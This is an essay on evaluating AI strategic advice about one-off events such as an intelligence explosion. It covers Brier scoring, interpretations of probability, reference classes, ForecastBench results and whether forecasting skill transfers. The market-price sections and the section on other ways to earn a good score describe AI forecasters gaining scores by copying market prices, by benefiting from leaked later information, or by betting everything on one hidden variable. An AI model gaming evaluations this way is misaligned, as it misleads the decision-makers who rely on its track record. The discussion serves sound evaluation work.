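# Judging AI strategic advice on one-off questions that no outcome can settle

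## One-off questions and what it takes to score an answer

Judging AI strategic advice on one-off questions means telling whether an AI system, here called the adviser, gives good forecasts and recommendations about events that happen once or never. A one-off question concerns an event with no close precedents and no repetitions, so an adviser cannot build a track record by answering it. The usual example is the intelligence explosion, a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI capability caused by AI systems doing AI research.

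A weather forecast can soon be checked against the ground truth, the fact needed to score an answer, and after a year or two there are enough scored forecasts to judge the forecaster. Forecasting questions like these resolve, meaning that criteria written in advance eventually settle them. On a one-off question, a decision-maker has to rely on other evidence, such as the adviser's record on questions that do resolve or the quality of its reasoning. How far such evidence supports the advice depends on what the adviser has claimed and why the ground truth is missing.

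### A forecast and a recommendation

Suppose that late in 2026 a government asks an adviser about an intelligence explosion. Let A be the statement "AI research and development is fully automated by the end of 2028", and let E be "an intelligence explosion occurs by the end of 2030". The adviser gives four probabilities:

- P(A) = 0.50
- P(E given A) = 0.40
- P(E given not A) = 0.02
- P(E) = 0.30

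It then recommends an emergency programme. All these figures are invented, and a coherence check would show that they are inconsistent with each other, but they follow the form of real advice, which gives some numbers about the world and then recommends an action.

To get from its four numbers to a recommendation, the adviser also needs a view about what the programme would change. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022), a plan for forecasting tournaments on threats to human survival, measures a policy's effect as the chance of the bad event without the policy minus the chance with it. In its illustration, a policy that cuts the risk of extinction from 10% to 8% is worth two percentage points. The adviser's four numbers include neither the chance of the event without the programme nor the chance with it. Its P(E) of 0.30 blends futures in which the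 government launches the programme with futures in which it does not. Two advisers could therefore agree on 0.30 and disagree completely about whether the programme would do any good.

People can agree on what each policy would do and still disagree about which to choose. Karger and colleagues imagine three policies: one costs $1 million and reduces a risk by 1%, one costs $100 million and reduces it by 2%, and one costs $1 billion and reduces it by 5%. A government that wants the most reduction per dollar would choose the first, while one that wants the largest reduction it can get for $100 million would choose the second. Both use the same estimates, so a critic who thinks the recommendation is wrong may still accept the forecast.

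Values come in as well, most plainly in the decision about when to sound an alarm. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, in *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022), work this through for forecasters of roughly the skill of superforecasters, people with a proven record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments. If a policymaker sets the threshold so that the alarm sounds for half of the real threats, it also sounds in 16% of the cases where there is no threat. Catching 84% of real threats raises the false alarms to 50%, and catching 99% raises them to 90%. The forecasters are no better or worse at any of these settings. Tetlock and colleagues assign the forecast to the analyst and the threshold to the policymaker, who has to weigh a missed catastrophe against a wasted mobilisation. An adviser that simply recommends an emergency programme has done both jobs, and the weighing may be nowhere on the page. (What such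 a programme would cost and save is a further matter.)

### How a ground truth can be missing

Sometimes the fact will arrive too late to help. The first of Karger and colleagues' ten challenges is that the questions that matter most to policy may take decades to resolve, and the time for acting may pass first. One of their sample questions is whether AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070. E resolves sooner, by the end of 2030, but a government that waited until then to learn whether its adviser was any good would have no use for the answer.

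Waiting does not help when a claim concerns the option not taken. Suppose an adviser predicts that a steep carbon tax would avert some climatic disaster, and the government declines to pass one. Nobody can then observe what the tax would have done. Karger and colleagues concede that such claims "can never be objectively resolved". Medical trials get round this problem by giving a drug to some patients and withholding it from others, but a policy like this can't be tested that way because there is no second world to compare with ours.

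Some claims are too vague to resolve. "AI will transform the economy within twenty years" may be true, but two honest judges living in the same future could disagree about whether it had come true. Karger and colleagues' version, annual global GDP growth above 15% by 2045, leaves them little room to disagree, but the measurable event may not be the one people were worried about. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) wanted terms precise enough to compare with past events, so he made estimates for human extinction and for the share of human resources that AI comes to control. Neither is the same as existential risk. He points out that extinction is narrower, because it leaves out permanent disempowerment, while AI control of resources is broader, because it could in principle even increase human potential. E is also too vague. Until somebody says how rapid a rise counts as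 an explosion, and on what measure, we can't tell what event the adviser's 0.30 refers to.

A forecast can also change the outcome it predicts. Tetlock and colleagues ask what a prudent American president would have done if briefings in the autumn of 2019 had raised his probability of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%. If he had acted and prevented the pandemic, the record would show a warning and no pandemic, just as it would after a false alarm. The adviser could avoid this problem by forecasting only what happens if nobody acts, but once somebody does act, that forecast becomes a claim about the option not taken.

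Some outcomes would leave nobody to score the forecasts. If one adviser puts the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 10% and another puts it at zero, their forecasts can be scored only if humanity survives. The second adviser would then get a perfect score and the first a slightly worse one. Scoring this question would therefore always favor the lowest estimate, however great the danger had been.

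Careful drafting can fix vague wording, and if an outcome comes late, historians at least can wait for it. The other obstacles to scoring an answer remain no matter how long anyone waits.

### The Brier score and calibration

When a question does resolve, the commonest way to mark the answer is the Brier score: the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome written as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, averaged over all the questions. Lower is better. A forecast of 30% earns (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49 if the event happens and (0.30 − 0)² = 0.09 if it does not. Someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25. (Karger and colleagues use a version that runs from 0 to 2, so their figures are double these.)

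The squaring makes honesty the best policy. If an event has a true chance q and a forecaster states p, the average penalty comes to

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term is zero only when p equals q, so a forecaster who believes the probability is 30% gains nothing, on average, by saying 20% to sound calm or 60% to sound urgent. The second term is chance, which skill cannot remove.

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events to which they give a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability they use. A well-calibrated forecaster can still be useless. In a field where 30% of things happen, someone who says 30% every time has perfect calibration and a Brier score of 0.21, but their forecasts don't help anyone tell one case from another. The Brier score improves when the forecaster can also distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

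Neither measure means much for a single case. One event gives a frequency of 0% or 100%, so every adviser who said anything in between looks miscalibrated. Even with a hundred forecasts of 30%, chance can still shift the result considerably. If the events are independent, a perfectly calibrated adviser would usually see between 21 and 39 of them come true.

The Brier score does not separate better advisers from worse ones any faster. Suppose one adviser always says 30% and another always says 10%, on independent questions where the true chance is 30%. The first adviser is exactly right, but has a 70% chance of scoring worse on any single question, because the lower forecast scores better whenever the event does not happen. The first adviser's advantage averages 0.04 per question, with a standard deviation of about 0.18. It therefore takes about 84 questions for the average advantage to be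 twice its standard error, a common rule of thumb for taking a difference seriously.

Forecasting tournaments get round this by scoring forecasters over many questions, which a one-off question doesn't allow. The American intelligence community sponsored the tournaments that made superforecasters well known, which included more than 400 questions over four years. Tetlock and colleagues report that their programme's average Brier scores were between 25% and 70% lower than those of the comparison groups, including a prediction market of analysts with access to classified information. The organisers also picked questions about events that experts considered between 10% and 90% likely, so that skill could be detected.

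One of the two advisers gives E a probability of 30%, and the other gives it 10%. If the intelligence explosion happens, the evidence favours the first adviser by 3 to 1, because the first gave it three times the probability that the second did. If it does not happen, the evidence favours the second by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3 to 1, because the second gave that outcome 90% and the first gave it 70%. An observer who began with no preference between the two would end up 75% confident in the first adviser's figure after an explosion, but only 56% confident in the second's if 2030 passed without one. Both advisers think an explosion is unlikely, so the observer will probably learn almost nothing from the outcome.

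The 3 to 1 ratio is also weaker evidence than it looks. It favours 30% over 10%, but it doesn't show how the adviser reached its number. A reckless adviser that had said 95% would beat the one that said 30% by slightly more than 3 to 1.

Changing the scoring rule does not extract more evidence from a single question. Karger and colleagues recommend logarithmic scoring for extreme risks, where the score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It is more sensitive than the Brier score to differences among small probabilities, and a forecaster who calls something impossible and then sees it happen receives a score of minus infinity. But the gap between two advisers' log scores on one question is the logarithm of the ratio given above (3 or 1.3), which is the same evidence in different units.

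According to Tetlock and colleagues, some critics of tournaments, including Nassim Taleb, object that it might take centuries to find out who is well calibrated about rare catastrophes, and that even then the verdict would rest on a single run of history. Tetlock and colleagues reply that nobody can avoid such probabilities by refusing to state them, since a government that prepares for one catastrophe ahead of another has implicitly judged their likelihood. That seems right, and it is a good reason to want the numbers, but it doesn't provide a way of scoring them.

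### What 30% can mean for something that happens once

It is fair to ask what the adviser's 0.30 could be right about. Philosophers have several accounts of probability, and they give different answers.

The simplest interpretation is that a probability is a frequency, the share of cases in some class that turn out a certain way. This works for dice and insurance but badly for a class with one member, where the frequency is 0 or 1 however chancy the event was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* includes Kennedy's assassination and the 2020 presidential election as examples of events that are unrepeatable in a strong sense, yet it seems natural to give them probabilities between 0 and 1. Richard von Mises, who defined probability as the long-run frequency in an endless series of trials, accepted that his definition does not cover single cases. He wrote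 that the phrase "probability of death", applied to one person, "has no meaning at all for us". A less strict version defines probability as how often the event would happen if the trial could be repeated endlessly. For E, that means replaying the years from 2026 to 2030 and counting explosions, and it is doubtful whether there is any fact about how that count would go.

Others take probability to be a propensity, a physical tendency of a situation to produce an outcome. Karl Popper wanted to make sense of statements like "this radium atom has a one-half chance of decaying within 1,600 years". On this reading, the adviser claims that the world of late 2026 has a tendency of a certain strength to produce an explosion. That may be true, but Donald Gillies objects that claims about the propensity of a single case are untestable. In the radium case, we can at least observe many other atoms.

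A third account treats probability as a degree of belief, which Bruno de Finetti tied to betting. An adviser who gives E a probability of 0.30 regards 30 cents as the fair price of a ticket that pays a dollar if E happens. This explains what a probability means for a single event, but the number describes the adviser's belief, not the event itself. The laws of probability require only that the adviser's probabilities be consistent with one another, so it could satisfy them by giving E either 0.30 or 0.999.

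Timothy Williamson's evidential probability comes closer to what a decision-maker wants. It is how strongly the present evidence supports a hypothesis, regardless of what anyone believes or how things turn out. The evidence in a criminal case, for example, can point to a suspect who later proves innocent. On this reading, an adviser that misjudges the evidence can be wrong about E before anything has happened. But Williamson declines to say how to measure evidential probability, and some philosophers doubt that it exists.

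Frank Ramsey offered a way to tie a belief about a single case back to a frequency, through the habit that produced the belief. He considered a man who habitually infers that a toadstool is unwholesome because it is yellow. Ramsey thought the man's best degree of belief that any particular yellow toadstool is unwholesome is the proportion of yellow toadstools that are. A track record works the same way, since it tests an adviser's habits, and we judge the next answer by how reliable those habits have been. But a yellow toadstool may also be small or grow in woodland, and the proportion that are unwholesome may be different among small toadstools or woodland ones.

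### Which class does an intelligence explosion belong to?

This is the reference class problem. The same event belongs to many classes with different frequencies, and the data don't determine which one to use. A man who wants to know his chance of living to 80 might also be a non-smoker and a philosophy professor, and each of these three groups has its own survival rate. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, repeat a sharper case from the literature. Alfred attended a rodeo where 99% of the people slipped in without paying. The share was 10% among the boy scouts and a third among the Canadians. Alfred was the only Canadian former scout there, so the narrowest class he belonged to contained no data on anyone else.

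Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that the problem isn't limited to the view that probabilities are frequencies, because the other main accounts of probability have their own versions of it. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) reaches the same conclusion in reply to a proposal to read individual probabilities as degrees of belief. It argues that calling them degrees of belief leaves open which objective considerations should constrain the belief.

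Roth and Tolbert describe a way to reduce disagreement between models when there are many cases. Suppose two statistical models predict which patients will return to hospital, and both fit the data but disagree about a substantial share of the patients. The patients on whom they disagree form a reference class of their own. Someone can check what happened to those patients, and the result will show that at least one model is wrong and how to correct it. Repeating the procedure shrinks the disagreement. However, the method needs many cases in the disputed region, and when two advisers disagree about E, that region contains only one event. Roth and Tolbert also say that the method does not settle the probability for one individual.

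People have had this disagreement about the intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky's *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, an essay on the forum Less Wrong, describes three candidate classes. One contributor to the forum classed the idea with beliefs in the coming of a new world, whose success rate he put at 0%. The economist Robin Hanson classed it with jumps in the rate of growth, of which he counted perhaps four: animal brains, humans, farming and industry. The human population doubled every 230,000 years among hunters and every 860 years among farmers, and the industrial economy came to double about every 15 years. Hanson extrapolated that the next phase would have a doubling time of one to two weeks. If Yudkowsky had to choose a class, he would choose the origin of life and the arrival of human design alongside evolution. That class has only two members, and neither supports the expectation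 that things will go on as before. He called this kind of argument "reference class tennis" and preferred to reason about causes.

His explanation of why base rates work elsewhere is useful. When students predict that they will finish an assignment ten days early, their past record of finishing one day early is a better guide, because the new assignment is much like the earlier ones. Farming and self-improving AI are hardly alike in that way. Hanson replied that he had never meant the growth record to end the discussion, and that what mattered was how well grounded each side's abstractions were, including "intelligence" and "self-improving". That standard is reasonable, but applying it to arguments takes the kind of judgment that a base rate was supposed to replace. *Multitudinous outside views*, a later forum post, raises the same problem with the forecaster's rule of starting from the rate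 of similar events, since the forecaster must first decide which events are similar.

Freitas-Groff's collection, which he describes as a rough exercise, shows how much the choice of class matters. His starting probability for human extinction from AI by 2070 runs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on the class and on how he combines the results. The share of species that die out when a much more intelligent one appears averages 6.7% by his weighting. Known threats to humanity, such as asteroids and engineered diseases, average about 0.005%. Blending the classes gives a single figure but still requires judgment. Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy used the record of ambitious goals in science and engineering to estimate at least a 1% chance of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people across the board) by 2036. His central estimate, which used his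 own weights for the various classes, was 8%, according to Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors*.

Freitas-Groff thinks comparing reference classes is still useful despite the tennis objection, because some classes are more plausible than others and the comparison at least shows which one a person must rely on to reach a high or low number. His own figures become more alarming as he gives more weight to what humans did to other animals. If an adviser offers 0.30 for E and cites history in support, it is fair to ask which class it used and what number it would have given from the next most plausible class.

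## What ForecastBench measures and how AI systems score on it

A government that cannot score its adviser on E can still check how well the adviser does on questions that resolve. The main public test comparing AI systems with superforecasters is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since 2024. In July 2026 the institute announced that several AI systems had probably matched superforecasters on it. The significance of that result depends on how the test is scored and what the forecasters can see before they answer.

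### How a round works

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes a bank of questions that a program refills every night from nine sources. Five are databases covering subjects such as armed conflict, share prices and economic statistics. A fixed template turns each data series into a yes-or-no "dataset question", such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% over this month's figure by a given date. "Market questions" come from the other four sources, which are platforms where people already bet or forecast: Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative.

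Every two weeks the organisers draw a set of questions from the bank. Each set originally had 1,000 questions, half of them about pairs of events. By August 2026 it had 500, split evenly between dataset and market questions. AI teams receive the set 24 hours before their forecasts are due, which leaves too little time to answer the questions by hand. Nobody knows the answers yet, so they cannot be in any system's training data.

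For each dataset question, forecasters give up to eight probabilities, for dates 7, 30, 90 and 180 days and 1, 3, 5 and 10 years ahead. For each market question, they give one probability, and the question resolves when the platform settles it. The first forecasts were due on 21 July 2024, so no three-year forecast can be resolved before July 2027. The dataset scores so far cover forecasts of at most one year, while the deadline for E is four years away.

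For each market question, forecasters also receive the probability that the platform's users currently give to the event. That probability is ten days old by the time forecasts are due.

The scores are Brier scores, but raw Brier scores aren't comparable when forecasters answer different questions. As Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds point out in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the superforecasters of 2024 and the latest models have no questions in common. The institute therefore adjusts for difficulty. On its main table, the tournament leaderboard, it measures the difficulty of a market question by the market's own error:

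adjusted score = forecaster's Brier score − Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due

A negative result means the forecaster beat the market. The superforecasters' median forecast scored 0.0830 on the 57 market questions that have resolved, and the market scored 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173. These figures come from *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post that recomputes the leaderboard from the institute's public data and code. Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute estimates their difficulty statistically.

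Since March 2026 the leaderboard has converted these scores to a Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Perfect foresight scores 100 and a constant forecast of 50% scores 50. Before taking the square root of a market score, the institute adds back the average difficulty of the market questions. The overall score is the unweighted average of the market and dataset scores, so the superforecasters' 57 resolved market questions together count as much as their 521 dataset questions.

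### From 2024 to the claim of parity

In the first round, Karger, Bastani and colleagues compared 17 language models with superforecasters and members of the public on 200 questions. The superforecasters beat the best model (p < 0.001). Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo did only about as well as the median member of the public, even with news searches and market prices.

In October 2025 the institute opened the benchmark to outside teams, who may use any tools they like. By early 2026 two entries were tied for second place, 0.017 Brier points behind the superforecasters. One was a preview of xAI's Grok 4.20, which answered each question eight times using web search and averaged the results. The other, from the forecasting company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, retrieves news, collects forecasts from several language models and uses another model to evaluate their reasoning.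 Bastani and colleagues judged that the remaining gap equaled about a year of progress. They extrapolated that AI would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

AI systems caught up with the superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026. On 16 July came the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, which named systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. It also reported that Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, the first time any model had done so. (An anonymous entry had passed them too.)

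The institute tested the hypothesis that each system was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's two, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. That is no reason to think they differ, but it is only weak evidence that they are equal, because a small sample can produce a high p-value even when there is a real difference. In the earlier example, it took about 84 questions to tell an adviser who says 30% from one who says 10%, and here the superforecasters have 57 resolved market questions.

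The lead on market questions is just as uncertain. Dominus puts Cassi's adjusted score at −0.0220, 0.0047 ahead of the superforecasters, but the 95% interval around each score is about seven times as wide as that lead. The institute acknowledges that the intervals overlap and calls the results "more consistent with superforecaster parity than with outperformance".

The evidence on dataset questions is broader. Seventeen submissions ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard that uses only those questions. A system typically appears there about ten days after it enters, when only its seven-day forecasts can have resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute itself thinks language models may have an advantage on such questions, which involve looking up a lot of data and working out base rates. It puts more weight on market questions because they often call for judgment about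 "novel, one-off events". (Whether a good score on them says anything about an unprecedented event is a separate problem.)

### A human baseline from July 2024

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, replied later in July with *Not So Fast*. The company objects that the human scores come from one exercise in July 2024, in which superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Discussion and updating are normally central to how they work, and the company cites randomised trials in which teams consistently beat individuals. It also doubts that the market questions are as novel as the institute suggests. Two of the institute's examples were whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

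Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, and the institute has some interest in its benchmark attracting attention. They agree on the main fact. The institute's own first caveat is that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and that the statistical extrapolation used to compare them with current systems grows less reliable over time.

It is unclear which side the old baseline favours. Good Judgment is probably right that the same people would do better in teams. But the superforecaster score is already the median of a group of about 40, and a group's median usually beats most of its members. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's October 2025 update, *How well can large language models predict the future*, complained that comparing this median with a single language model was unfair to the model. The complaint applies less to Cassi's system, which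 combines several models. Market prices may also be more accurate now than in 2024, perhaps because traders use AI, which would make beating them by 0.02 harder than it was then.

The two groups also faced different mixes of easy and hard market questions. Dominus checked whether this explained the superforecasters' edge over the market and found that correcting for it changed their score by only 0.0006.

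The published index can mislead anyone who compares scores from different months. In April the superforecasters scored 80.3 on market questions, against 75.8 for the best AI entry, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. By August they had fallen to 75.6, and Cassi's system led with 76.6. The superforecasters had made no new forecasts between those dates. Their index fell because the average difficulty of the market questions, which is used in converting scores to the index, had risen by 37%. The change in ranking was real, though, because the same conversion applies to everyone on any given date. Without the conversion, the best AI entry went from about 0.002 worse than the market in April to 0.022 better in August.

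New human forecasts would settle more than any of these corrections. The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 but seems to have published no results by early December. On 19 November, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* stated that AI forecasters "equal or beat top human performance" on benchmarks such as ForecastBench, but ForecastBench's human forecasts apparently still came from the 2024 sample.

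Metaculus, one of the platforms that supply the market questions, runs its own tournaments, in which its professional forecasters and AI bots answer the same questions in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. In its reply, Good Judgment had cited Metaculus professionals as winning every quarterly contest "by a large margin", but their leads in the two latest seasons were not large. Four of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every individual bot.

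This is better evidence of near-parity than the ForecastBench leaderboard, because it doesn't depend on a two-year-old sample or a difficulty adjustment. Other results from 2026 are consistent with it. In September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says they are now close, though he has been working with Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasters.

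### How much of the score is the market price?

A system can do well on market questions by repeating the price it receives. Good Judgment's reply cites the institute's earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. Cassi's entry in early 2026 included a step that compared its forecast with the market price and, if the two differed a lot, had a language model reconsider the forecast. That step improved its score by nearly 0.01 Brier points. The superforecasters also had the price, and one wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right".

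Dominus works out what a forecaster would score by copying. The table gives Brier Index values for market questions in August 2026.

| Forecaster | Market index |
|---|---|
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters (2024) | 75.6 |
| Copying the price on the day forecasts were due | 72.3 |
| Copying the price supplied with the question | 70.9 |
| The institute's own test models, given the price | 68.1 |
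| The same models without the price | 51.5 |

The institute's models barely beat a constant forecast of 50% when they aren't given the market price, and even with it they do worse than if they had repeated it unchanged. These models lack the search tools that outside teams use, so they are a weak baseline. But no busy market supplies a reliable price for E, so a government considering an adviser's ForecastBench record should also want its score without the price. The institute publishes a leaderboard that excludes models given the price.

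The table also shows that a current price scores 1.3 points better than the ten-day-old one, a larger gap than the one point between Cassi's system and the superforecasters. A system with web access could look up the current price before submitting. Outside observers can't tell which systems do this, because the teams don't publish what information their models receive.

Dominus then tested whether each of 527 entries beat the market. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. Without the correction, only Cassi's entry from May 2026 (p = 0.004) and the superforecaster median (p = 0.017) were significantly better. About 90 of the entries could plausibly be only as good as the market. If so, about two of them would be expected to look significantly better by chance.

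Dominus argues that it is fair to read these two results without the correction, because other people had singled out both forecasters before the analysis began. That seems right for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's reference point from the start. It is less convincing for Cassi, because the institute singled out its entry for topping the leaderboard on much the same data that Dominus later tested. If all 90 entries were only as good as the market and their luck was independent, the best of them would still look as good as Cassi's about 30% of the time. The institute's parity claim has a similar weakness, because the top entry among hundreds has probably had some luck, and testing it on new questions would show how much.

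The forum analysis is too harsh in one respect. Dominus describes the 442 entries as losing to the price they were shown, but the test uses adjusted scores, which compare each forecast with the price on the due date. The price supplied with the questions was older and less accurate by about 0.0076 Brier points, so all the entries would look somewhat better against it. On the published index, 69 of 273 entries score higher than someone copying the older price would.

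*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026), a preprint from a group that builds forecasting systems, reaches a similar conclusion about ordinary language models. It covers 25 rounds from July 2024 to May 2026. It starts with a statistical model that predicts outcomes from the market price alone, adds a language model's forecast, and measures how much the predictions improve. The average improvement was about 0.001 nats (a unit of information), which means the combined forecast gave roughly 0.1% more probability to the actual outcome than the price alone did. Newer models did no better than older ones. The superforecasters added about 0.09 nats, or roughly 9% more probability, though only one round of human forecasts was available.

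These results mostly cover standard models that the institute runs itself. Research systems from outside teams did modestly better, but Vaticinus Research considers that signal fragile. The preprint therefore gives good reason to doubt that a new language model will beat the market unaided, but it provides much less evidence about whether a system like Cassi's can.

The institute addresses the copying problem with its scoring rule, which subtracts the market's error, so a forecaster can rank above the market only by outperforming it. The institute also told Dominus that the due-date price is the right standard for tournament entries, since they have the tools to find current information. Both points are sound, but a reader who sees only that a system scored 70 would not know that copying the market would have scored 71. Dominus recommends that the institute mark the copying score on the leaderboard.

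Good Judgment also describes a *Financial Times* test on decisions by the Federal Reserve, America's central bank. An AI system only matched the market and, according to its own explanations, relied heavily on market trackers. The company adds that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Before the September 2025 rate cut, they held their forecast of a cut at 100% while the market stayed in the low 90s. This evidence covers only one type of question and comes from the company that sells the forecasts.

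### A baseline with no language model

Copying a market price doesn't require a language model. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) compares four AI systems with a baseline that repeats the market price on market questions and gives the historical base rate on dataset questions. On 400 ForecastBench questions from October and November 2025, the baseline scored 69.9 on the Brier Index. Murphy's own system, which searches the web and rewrites a summary of its evidence after each step, scored 3.4 points higher, a statistically significant difference. Grok scored 1.4 points higher than the baseline and Cassi's system about one point higher, but neither difference was significant. The fourth system, Foresight-32B, scored below the baseline.

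Murphy's system did best on dataset questions. On market questions it finished 2.3 points above the price, but the difference wasn't significant. None of the other systems significantly beat the price either. The comparison included only 200 market questions, so it could easily have missed a modest advantage. It also predates the Cassi entry behind the July claim, so the two results don't conflict.

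The winner's result warrants caution because Murphy designed the system and because it did not forecast under the same conditions as its rivals. The rivals' forecasts were live entries from autumn 2025, made before anyone knew the answers. Murphy ran his system months later, with a newer language model, on questions that had already resolved. This is a backtest, in which the researcher tries to limit a system to what it could have known on a past date and then scores it against the known outcome.

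Backtests are quick, but they are open to temporal leakage, meaning that information from after the supposed forecast date reaches the forecaster. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of leakage that a date filter can't prevent. A search for "wuhan", limited to results from before December 2018, prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only with the Covid-19 pandemic. The search engine ranks old pages using what people have come to care about since, so even if every page predates the cutoff, the results would hint to a system forecasting as if from 2018 that a virology laboratory in Wuhan was worth attention.

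Murphy took more precautions than most. He chose language models whose stated training data ended before the questions began, filtered searches by date, blocked the sites that held the answers and had a language model screen the results for leaks. A second model checked what was left and found later information in 1.5% of the search results. But an old page that ranks highly because of later events contains no later information, so it would pass that check. Murphy also warns that stated training dates and date filters don't rule out leaks. A live entry on ForecastBench would avoid the problem, but it would mean waiting for the questions to resolve.

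## Whether forecasting skill carries over to unprecedented events

ForecastBench has so far scored forecasts that look at most a year ahead, on subjects such as share prices, protests and football. A government that treats those scores as a reason to believe the adviser's 0.30 for E is assuming transfer, meaning that skill shown on one kind of question carries over to another. Written out in full, the argument needs five premises:

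1. The adviser's score reflects good judgement.
2. That judgement is general, so it works across subjects and over longer periods.
3. The question about an intelligence explosion rewards the same abilities as the scored questions.
4. Making the forecast does not change the outcome.
5. The adviser behaves the same way when it knows that no score will arrive in time to matter.

If one of these premises fails, the score still measures how well the adviser does on questions like those it has already answered. The support left for the 0.30 depends on which premise fails and how badly.

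### The case for transfer

The best reason to expect forecasting skill to carry over is that good forecasters seem to owe much of their success to general habits. The Good Judgment Project, the research programme that identified the superforecasters, asked about a wide range of subjects. Tetlock and colleagues mention the survival of the Assad regime, the gap between German and Spanish bond yields, and casualties in naval clashes in the China seas. Hardly anyone is an expert on all of these. According to the researchers' summary, quoted in AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the top forecasters scored higher on intelligence and political knowledge than an already able group, but they were also more open-minded and spent more time deliberating and updating their forecasts. They benefited from training in probability and from working in teams.

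Someone with these habits can approach an unfamiliar question by looking for a base rate, breaking the event into steps and revising the answer as evidence comes in. The adviser has already done some of this by estimating the chance that AI research becomes fully automated, and then the chance of an explosion with and without full automation.

Superforecasters' skill also seems to hold up over somewhat longer waits. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a 2019 review by Luke Muehlhauser, reproduces a chart from an unpublished Good Judgment Project report. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters did roughly no better than chance at predicting the outcome. Superforecasters did substantially better than chance, and were about as accurate as they were at 125 days. Muehlhauser thinks this is at least compatible with their accuracy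 declining "fairly slowly" over longer periods, but says nobody can know.

I would not dismiss this argument, and neither should a government.

If two advisers differ only in their track records, the one with the better record is the one to prefer, but it is much less clear how strong that preference should be.

### Other ways to earn a good score

An adviser can score well without judging well. It can copy the market price, or a backtest can leak later information to it. Paleka and colleagues describe a third way, in which a system bases all its forecasts on a guess about one unknown. Suppose that in September 2024 a system faces a hundred questions about American politics and economics in 2025, and many of the answers depend on who wins the presidential election. An honest forecaster estimates each answer under both winners and averages the two. A system that simply assumes one winner is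 about equally likely to get an excellent or a terrible score on the whole set. If many systems enter, the top scorer may well be one that happened to guess the winner correctly.

Paleka and colleagues don't know whether current systems do this, and they doubt that the systems are consistent enough to keep it up. But the same result can occur without a deliberate gamble. If some systems lean towards fast change and others towards slow change, those whose lean matches the period will do well on many questions at once.

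For E, the obvious hidden variable is the speed of AI progress. An adviser that has always assumed fast progress will have done well on recent questions about AI, but its dozens of correct answers may all rest on that one assumption. A government should therefore check how the adviser did on subjects where change came more slowly than people expected.

### Forecasts that took decades to score

Evidence about longer horizons is scarce, because few people have made long-range forecasts that anyone can check. Muehlhauser studied forecasts from earlier decades and learned little from most of them. Many were too vague. A 1964 forecast predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate they had to be. Most gave no probabilities. They also usually lacked a simple baseline for comparison, such as an extrapolation of the existing trend, so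 he couldn't tell difficult forecasts from easy ones. He commissioned a new study of old forecasts and decided it didn't support any major conclusions either. The Good Judgment Project avoided most of these faults, but its questions mostly looked one to six months ahead.

*Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports some of the best data on long-range forecasting. The data come from questions that Philip Tetlock put to specialists and other forecasters in 1988 and 1997 and could not fully score until 2022. In both years, forecasters estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions would break away. The researchers picked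 subjects that change slowly to give forecasters a fair chance of showing some skill.

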